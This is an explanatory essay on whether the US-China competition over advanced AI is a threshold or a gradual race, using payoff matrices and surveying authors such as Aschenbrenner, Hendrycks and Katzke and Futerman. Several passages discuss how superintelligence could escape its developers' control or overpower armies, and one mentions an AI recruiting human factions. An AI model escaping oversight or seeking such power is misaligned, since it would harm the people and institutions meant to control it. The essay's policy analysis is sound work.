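# Threshold Races and Gradual Races in Advanced AI

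## What separates a threshold race from a gradual race

A technology race is a contest in which rival states or firms each try to develop a capability before the others do. Many people describe the competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly between the United States and China, as a race, but they disagree about how much a competitor gains by being first. In a threshold race, most of the value comes from reaching one particular level of capability, and the first to reach it may gain an advantage that its rivals cannot undo. In a gradual race, each improvement adds a little wealth or military strength, so a state that trails by a year is somewhat poorer or weaker. The type of race affects how much a state should risk to be first and how much it should fear a rival that is ahead.

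### The basic terms

The threshold most writers have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. Definitions vary. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, uses human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security, reports that most of its contributors' definitions share a few elements: useful tasks, performance at or above the human level, general scope and some autonomy. Each of these comes in degrees, so the threshold has no sharp boundary. A system might match people at nine-tenths of office work and fail at the rest, or do all of it but only under supervision, and no agreed rule settles whether either would count as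 AGI.

Some authors build a sharp threshold into their definition of AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. This is sensible for a model of a race with a finish line, but the model cannot be evidence that AI has a finish line because it assumes one.

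Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* ties the arrival of superintelligence to whether scaling laws continue to hold, meaning that models keep improving predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. A faster route would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and so rapidly accelerates progress.

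First-mover advantage is the extra value of reaching a capability before a rival, which Abraham and colleagues express as the difference between the first mover's payoff and the second mover's. They give the second mover a positive payoff too, since a country can use a technology that someone else invented. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, armed forces and countries, has two opposite effects on a race. It reduces the inventor's lead as rivals copy the invention, but it is also the only way anyone, including the inventor, benefits much from the invention. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the US Department of War's latest AI strategy in terms of the second effect, as a bet that the side that learns and fields AI fastest will win.

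The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the era, since a technology that was enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the political outcome it wanted. The comparison is loose, since Washington held back much of its force in all of those wars. But it shows that being much more powerful is not the same as having a decisive advantage, and a lot of writing about the AI race confuses the two.

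### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who argue over whether AI has a threshold are often answering different questions: whether the capability itself jumps, whether its consequences jump, or whether governments believe that either will. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A capability can grow smoothly and still have sudden consequences. If a state starts with no missiles and adds 100 kilometres to their range every year, it cannot hit a rival's capital 1,000 kilometres away for nine years, and in the tenth year it can. The technology improves no faster that year than in any other, but its range now meets a fixed requirement set by geography. Quantum codebreaking works the same way, since a machine below the required size cannot break any codes.

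The possible AI threshold that most worries strategists is the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can fire them. Partial success is nearly worthless, because a few surviving missiles are enough for a terrible retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could get a state over this threshold. The operation is enormously complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery.

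A capability can advance suddenly while its effects arrive gradually. CNAS argues that a state which built AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power by finding valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this conversion might sometimes fail. Institutions also slow the effects. According to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, the US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. A system that appeared overnight would have to go through the same process before troops could use it.

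What governments believe can differ from both. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps collection, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a government that fears its rival will soon be capable of one may launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps places the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. That ambiguity might not end with AGI, since CNAS warns that its emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. Governments could also fail to notice a real threshold until after it had passed, because people recognise advances in AI with a lag, as Webster (2025) observes in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*.

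### What being first is worth

For example, if two states compete for a total value of 100, the leader in a gradual race might get 55 and the follower 45, so first place is worth 10 more than second. In a threshold race the leader gets all 100, so first place is worth 100 more.

The total is the same in both races, and a state with an even chance of winning can expect 50 in either. But the gap between winning and losing is 10 in the gradual race and 100 in the threshold race. Suppose a crash programme would raise a state's chance of coming first by ten percentage points. The programme is worth 1 in the gradual race and 10 in the threshold race. A government that wrongly thinks it is in a threshold race will therefore overvalue speed by up to a factor of ten, and so spend too much money, give up too much safety or accept too much risk of war to gain it. One that wrongly thinks it is in a gradual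 race will undervalue speed by up to the same factor, and may lose everything.

The example assumes that the winner keeps its winnings, which has not always happened. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If the 100 is spread over ten years, at 10 a year, and the leader takes everything for four years and half for the remaining six, the leader collects 70 and the follower 30, so being first is worth 40. Asia Society offers the nuclear case as part of an argument that AI has no clear finish line. It seems to me better evidence for the narrower claim that a race can have a finish line and still give the winner only a temporary advantage.

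The example also fixes the total at 100 no matter how the two states behave. In a real race, their behaviour can shrink the total, for instance if haste causes accidents that hurt both. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this.

### Three tools from game theory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the gradual race, suppose each state can develop AI at a steady or fast pace. If both choose the same pace, each can expect a payoff of 50. If only one goes fast, it takes the lead and gets 55. Each cell lists State A's payoff first.

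| | State B: steady | State B: fast |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: steady** | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| **State A: fast** | 55, 45 | 50, 50 |

If both states are steady, either could gain 5 by speeding up alone, so this is not an equilibrium. If both are fast, a state that slowed down alone would drop from 50 to 45, so both stay fast. With threshold payoffs (0 and 100 in place of 45 and 55), the equilibrium is the same, but the penalty for slowing down alone rises from 5 to 50. Speed itself has no downside in this table, so the states end up no worse off than if both had stayed steady.

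The prisoner's dilemma is what can happen when speed does have a cost. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. For two states, let 4 stand for a state's best outcome and 1 for its worst:

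| | State B: careful | State B: fast |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A: fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A prefers to go fast (4 against 3). If B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. A promise to be careful does not help by itself, because each state would gain by breaking it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game of this type between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

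A coordination game, in the form that matters here, needs only one change. Swap the 3 and the 4, so that a state would rather share a careful race than win a reckless one:

| | State B: careful | State B: fast |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State A: fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now there are two equilibria, because each state will be careful if it expects the other to be careful and go fast if it expects the other to go fast. When both are careful, neither is tempted to cheat, so the obstacle is now a lack of trust. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough first-mover advantage produces the prisoner's dilemma, and a large enough shared risk produces the coordination game.

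Their basic model assumes that both governments see the same payoffs, and they list differing perceptions among its limitations. The tables show that one government's belief in a winner-take-all prize can be enough to make both go fast. Suppose State A believes it is in the prisoner's dilemma while State B believes it is in the coordination game. A goes fast whatever B does. B would have preferred a careful race, but if it understands how A sees things, it expects A to go fast, and its best reply is to do the same.

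### The positions and what divides them

One view is that the first state to reach superintelligence wins decisively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, where he expects a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief takes the rival view that AI is a continuous technology, with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and that it rewards whoever adopts it most widely. A third view is that progress is gradual but doesn't keep rivals level. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses that term for a state of competition in which feedback among AI capability, its use across the economy and investment keeps widening the leader's economic lead.

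Webster instead distinguishes three camps. "Sprinters" expect AGI soon and permanent gains for whoever gets it first, "marathoners" expect uneven progress sector by sector, and "skeptics" think AGI is decades away if it comes at all. He associates self-reinforcing gains with the sprinters. In Sytsma's model, however, a lead can reinforce itself without any sudden leap in AI, so even a gradual race can leave one competitor permanently out of reach.

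Several disagreements underlie this distinction. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman published by Kritik Bakış, sorts possible futures by whether AI becomes superintelligent or stays bounded and uneven, whether followers can catch up easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier at all, with intermediate answers possible for each. On China, CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The adoption view and Sytsma's differ on how easily followers catch up. Early leads fade if followers' imitation and investment close gaps faster than feedback opens them; otherwise, even a modest lead can grow into dominance.

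Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state could win the race by every economic measure and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

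## The view that the first state to reach superintelligence wins decisively

Fearon's doubt about nuclear weapons concerns the last step of a longer argument. In that argument, AI systems first take over the work of improving AI. Progress then speeds up so much that a rival a few months behind the leader is years behind in capability. Finally, the leader uses this gap to gain weapons, cyber power or economic control before the rival can catch up. If any step fails, the first state to reach superintelligence does not win decisively. People who accept every step still disagree about whether a state should race, deter its rivals or hold back.

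### From automated research to a large lead

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It depends heavily on the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, describes a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. The pace changes at what Bostrom calls the "crossover", the point where AI begins to do most of the work of improving itself. Until then, a project depends mostly on ideas and tools from the rest of the world, which its rivals can use too, but after the crossover it can increase its lead. If the first project completes its takeoff before a second reaches the crossover, Bostrom thinks it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

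In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Nominally, that is the labour of a million researchers. They suppose that it makes AI development only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated research could improve algorithms enough in one year to equal a 100,000-fold increase in computing power. He compares this to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He concedes that scarce computing power for experiments, work that still needs humans, and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms could all be bottlenecks, but he doubts that any of them would definitively slow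 progress. The shortage of computing power looks the most serious, because a million AI researchers sharing the same chips can't run a million times as many experiments.

Faster progress magnifies a lead. If the leader's AI is improving at ten times the old pace, a six-month head start is worth about five years of ordinary progress. But if progress levels off after the intelligence explosion, a follower on the same path will reach the same level six months after the leader did. The leader may therefore have only those six months to do something its rival cannot undo.

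The gap also has to be wide enough to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state whose AI is at level 30 of some scale might dominate a state at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. A rival can also narrow the gap by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), since having the weights means having the model. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out the most capable states.

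In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether one project could outgrow everyone else. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took the rest of the world by surprise, but without such speed he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His objection is weaker for a superpower than for a company, because a superpower starts with a large share of the world's wealth and weapons and needs a much smaller leap.

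### From a lead in AI to power over rivals

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War as its example of a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, much as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts for technology in general.

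If military technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the 20 or 30 years that the coalition had over Iraq. A six-month lead would be equivalent to only five years, and it would take a pace 40 times faster than normal to make it equivalent to 20. Accordingly, Aschenbrenner says that months could be decisive only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

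The coalition had also had decades to manufacture its weapons and train people to use them. A state two years ahead in AI might design an unbeatable arsenal long before it could build one. Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build factories and weapons faster than any human workforce could, or that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves if they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. Hacking suits a short lead better because it needs little new hardware, but it would have to work on the first attempt against nearly everything that matters.

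Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. The leading state might achieve this by making the oceans transparent enough to find every missile submarine, by locating every mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive its attack. Only a strategic monopoly would leave rivals entirely at the leading state's mercy, so subnuclear dominance isn't a decisive strategic advantage.

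They suggest that if only one state had superintelligence, it might overpower its rivals as completely as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. People in Grace's discussion had already argued over this example. Some said that a few hundred men with better technology had twice conquered an empire of millions. Others replied that disease was responsible for much of the Spanish success and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human factions as well. A state armed with AI could do the same, but it would then be winning partly by diplomacy, and its rival could look for allies too.

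Economic control is the slowest route. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could bring growth of tens of percent a year. After ten years, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would be about 14 times larger, and one growing by 3 percent would be 1.3 times larger. If the two started at the same size, the first would end up about ten times larger than the second. But the rival would have most of a decade to copy the technology, steal it or attack.

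The leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by using it against the other contestants. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the winner stopping all other AI programmes by threats or by force, which it would have to be willing to do. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this choice with the one the United States faced when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was about to get them. It could attack and win, or let its advantage lapse and live through the Cold War, and it did the latter. An attack might also have failed. A participant in Grace's discussion noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it.

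### Racing for the lead, or deterring it

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first, with time to spare. Writing in 2024, he expected China to become a serious competitor by stealing American algorithms and building more data centres. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He feared that if the Chinese government won, it could impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt.

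He also thinks that a lead is the best protection against accidents. A state two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were trustworthy and still be 18 months ahead, but with only a two-month lead it couldn't pause without risking its position. He therefore sees moving quickly before the explosion as a way to gain time for caution during it.

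Aschenbrenner considers an AI treaty fanciful. The superpowers could reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building some more would have gained little. If a few months of AI progress are decisive, a country that cheated would gain a decisive lead. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against its spread.

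This offer would come when an American victory is certain, which is when China has the strongest reason to attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects enormous incentives for first strikes. He hopes the deal would prevent a last-ditch attack, but for that to work, Chinese leaders would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a state that would soon be able to disarm them.

The case for racing has official support. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a more recent version from President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

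Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could bring a monopoly on power and conclude that nobody should be allowed to try for one. A Manhattan Project for AI would need a huge complex of data centres, which would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. They doubt that China would wait for the United States to finish. They want each power to deter the others by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance.

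Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of losing control of AI above 10 percent if they thought the alternative was defeat. That is over 30,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, when he put the highest acceptable risk of the bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who accept the case for racing have reason not to race. They start from two of the racers' own assumptions rather than disputing them. The first is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it. The second is that states are reasonably rational, care above all about their survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

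To gain a decisive advantage, a state's military capability must grow extremely fast, because if it grew gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects or intervene once they saw what was coming. The new capability must also be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China today, but that it will not risk losing even one major city to do so.

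If China's leaders understand this, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They might respond with a preventive attack on data centres and chip factories, perhaps a limited cyber or conventional one, hoping that Washington would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They might instead steal the research, but stronger American protections against theft would give rivals more reason to consider force.

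Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find fault with each. China might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thinks it can win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. This counts against Aschenbrenner, since the comfortable lead he wants for safety is the one most likely to provoke an attack.

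War may be less likely than they suggest. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, doubt that without concrete evidence political leaders would take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival for something as ostensibly harmless as running data centres. They add that either state might still take the risk if it saw that an intelligence explosion had begun, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

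A state that avoids war and builds superintelligence may then lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own premise, that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, makes loss of control both worse and more probable, though they do not estimate how likely it is. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower the army of the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, which leaves developers little time to adapt their methods of control. Competition pushes them to spend that time on making the system more capable.

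The claim about severity follows from the premise, but the claim about probability is less secure because fast progress might also speed up research on control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that more capable AI could help with safety research, both as a subject of study and as a source of labour. They reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it.

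A state that keeps control of its superintelligence may still lose its democracy. Whoever commands a system that can defeat foreign armies can also use it to overpower domestic opponents. That commander might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security services. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligent system would do so only if its designers had built it to put the constitution above its operators, which would be hard to work out in a secret, hurried project. Aschenbrenner hopes that the checks and balances of the American constitution would hold, while Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could constrain so much power.

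The danger to democracy fits less well with their assumption that states care most about survival, since a country can survive a coup. But the danger matters a great deal to anyone who wants the United States to win because it is a democracy.

### Why Katzke and Futerman think restraint can hold

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face what they call a trust dilemma, which is a coordination game: each side would rather restrain itself than race, provided that the other does the same. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here with State A's first. (In their own table, the numbers fit this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

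| | State B: restrain | State B: race |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: restrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State A: race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the probability that the other state restrains itself, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

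The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2 here. If it were 9, each state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would not race. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would not. Aschenbrenner in effect believes the value is more than 10, because he thinks a state with a large enough lead can probably avoid the dangers of racing.

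Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state does race. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It therefore chooses the smaller risk and races. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If war would be just as bad, and its likelihood doesn't depend on whether control fails, a war risk of just over 11 percent would raise the total risk of racing to 20 percent and remove the reason to race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would also remove that reason.

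For such an agreement to work, each state would have to check that the other was complying without learning too many of its secrets. Katzke and Futerman think these checks would be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would look different from most civilian AI. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make the checks harder.

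The work has become more commercial since they wrote, which weakens this part of their case. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes labs and investors organising around the possibility that AI will soon improve itself. OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of a rival company, to lead its work on self-improving AI, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. If the companies developing superintelligence also sell ordinary AI services, inspectors will find it harder to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one.

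### If the rival does not stop

Advocates of racing reply that a state that holds back alone lets its rival reach superintelligence first, and may still suffer the consequences if the rival loses control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose racing for a monopoly, but they agree that a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues also think states would break any treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of a new race might be enough to deter states from breaking one.

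Their payoffs are consistent with the racers' view on this point, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too (1 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result. In their matrix, a state that races alone gets 4 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Each gets 3 if both hold back, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers. Racing still gives a state the higher payoff whatever the other side does. They are unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will, but they argue that a state is seldom certain of this and can influence what its opponent does.

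Restraint is a state's best response to a racing rival only if joining the race would be worse than being dominated. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this in a model where the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the whole value of winning. A government that thought extinction was likely might see joining as worse, but one that put the risk at a few percent and considered domination by its rival nearly as bad as extinction probably would not.

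Supporters of racing must believe that their rival will continue, that their own state can win, that its lead will survive theft and sabotage, and that it can keep control of what it builds. Supporters of restraint must believe that governments will recognise the dangers in time and that each can see enough of what the other is doing. Those who rely on deterrence need rivals to be able to detect and damage a project before it succeeds. Slower development would help with both deterrence and inspections, and some groups now call for it directly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

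Much also depends on why China would race. Aschenbrenner expects China to race whatever the United States does, because it will see soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar investments. If he is right, American restraint wastes time that the United States will need. Rendall and colleagues judge that, as of October 2026, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint could change that, in which case the United States would have created the competitor it was trying to beat.

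## The view that AI has no finish line and rewards wide adoption

One reason China may not be racing to superintelligence is that its leaders have other goals for AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and do not aim at AGI. People who think such improvements are the right goal usually compare AI to electricity, which had no finish line and made countries richer and stronger as more of their firms and armed forces learned to use it.

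### How a general-purpose technology pays off

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computers, has so many uses that it can eventually change most of an economy. But it does little by itself. When factories first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory floor around the work. Factories also needed electricians, power stations and managers who understood the new layout. Economists call such things complements because each makes the others more valuable.

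Suppose Country A invents an AI system that makes its users 20 percent more productive, and 10 percent of its workers use it. Its output rises by about 2 percent. Country B has an older system that makes its users 15 percent more productive, but 40 percent of its workers use it, so its output rises by about 6 percent. A gains a third as much as B even though it has the better technology. To match B with the same share of workers using AI, A would need a system that made its users 60 percent more productive.

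But B's system must do nearly as much as A's. If the older version were worthless, as a nuclear bomb is until it can sustain a chain reaction, B would gain nothing no matter how many workers used it.

### How the United States overtook Britain

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the historical case for adoption. Most theories of how technology affects great powers centre on the moment of innovation, according to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which introduces his book of that name. In these theories, a country rises by pioneering a few leading industries, such as electricity and chemicals in the late 19th century. Ding focuses instead on which country spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest.

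One of his cases is the United States between 1870 and 1914, when it took economic leadership from Britain. Ding told The Wire China that America was very far from the frontier of scientific research, and that Britain and Germany were ahead in new chemical inventions. America's main advantage was in adopting interchangeable parts. New machine tools could cut wood and metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product, so workers no longer had to file each piece to fit. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles could all use similar tools and skills, so each industry could use what the others had learned.

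In Ding's account, a country whose productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades eventually turns its wealth into military and diplomatic influence. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said his book is about how the technology of the First Industrial Revolution made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove its rise. He said he does not claim to explain completely why Britain became a great power.

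The same caution applies to the American case. The United States also had a fast-growing population, abundant raw materials and a huge domestic market, and there have been too few industrial revolutions for anyone to separate these causes with much confidence. But the case does show that a country can trail in science and still overtake the leaders. That took more than 40 years, though, and anyone who expects a few months to decide the AI race will doubt that a follower would have that long.

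### Why capable models take time to matter

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. They write that calling AI "normal" is not meant "to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and they object to treating AI as if it were a separate species.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes AI methods, the applications that developers build with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which moves at its own pace. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates this with programming. The large language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, people adapt what they do to the technology, and software might become extremely personalised. A laboratory can complete the first stage alone and in secret, but the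 last two depend on millions of other people.

This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. Passing a law exam shows that a model's method has improved, but not that the model can handle a client who leaves out half the facts, or that a law firm can rely on it without checking everything. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit the speed of change.

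The Cipher Brief essay applies similar reasoning to armed forces. It argues that the US military needs models that suit particular tasks and that it has tested, certified and built into its systems, even if they aren't the best available. The advantage may therefore go to whoever adopts such models fastest across a whole force. The essay's preferred precedent is Cold War arms control, which it credits with stabilising relations with the Soviet Union while the American economy boomed.

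The essay has better evidence about adoption than about thresholds. It reports that the chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance has more than 100 million daily users, that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. These figures suggest that Chinese AI is cheap and popular and that Chinese factories are automating quickly. They cannot show whether a much more capable system could do something that no number of cheap ones could, as believers in a threshold expect.

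### Why a lead may not become dominance

Someone can expect AGI soon and still doubt that AI has a finish line. Very advanced AI might easily defeat today's AI, but by then the rival will have better AI too. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, there may be no single step in capability that lets a state dominate a rival one step behind, so a state would need to be well ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a leader may struggle to open a wide gap. If each increase in computing power and data brings a smaller improvement than the last, the leader has to work harder for its next step than the follower does to catch up. The follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's outputs, or steal the better model's weights. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model, and they concede that AI companies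 may learn to prevent theft, perhaps with help from AI.

Chan notes that Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar ones. He thinks these campaigns are serious but do not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own.

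A lead in adopting AI should be harder to steal than a lead in inventing it. A state that copies a model, whether by stealing its weights or by distillation, does not also get the data centres to run millions of copies or the firms and armed forces that know how to use them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that states can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build these weapons quickly, but comparatively slow progress in robotics weakens that answer.

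These doubts lead Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as each side gets if both hold back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, on their new numbers, a state that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if its rival races (1 against 0). Scepticism about a decisive advantage is therefore not enough, on these payoffs, to make restraint the better choice, because a state with any doubt about its rival should still expect to do better by racing. If racing alone were worth only 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also recommend cooperation and, more tentatively, deterrence, which could change the payoffs further.

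Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a simpler argument from the history of electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and founders got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies, and he thinks the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a state either had them or didn't. But when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. Alexander thinks AI is more like the bomber, since a state two years behind still has a model, though a worse one.

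Alexander allows one exception, a fast takeoff, in which a United States six months behind China might find overnight that China had fusion power and starships. He is sceptical of this because computing power often limits progress, and he thinks an AI that changed so fast would probably escape its owner's control. He objects to the inconsistency of people who dismiss the dangers of AI because they see it as just another technology, but reject any delay because they think the country must win the race.

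One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that the race for cars had a clear winner, the United States, which led from about 1900 until the 1960s. The reader noted that this period included both world wars, and that by the second, German forces had more horses than trucks, unlike American forces. Others answered that Germany was also less industrialised in general and short of oil, so losing a race for one technology explains little.

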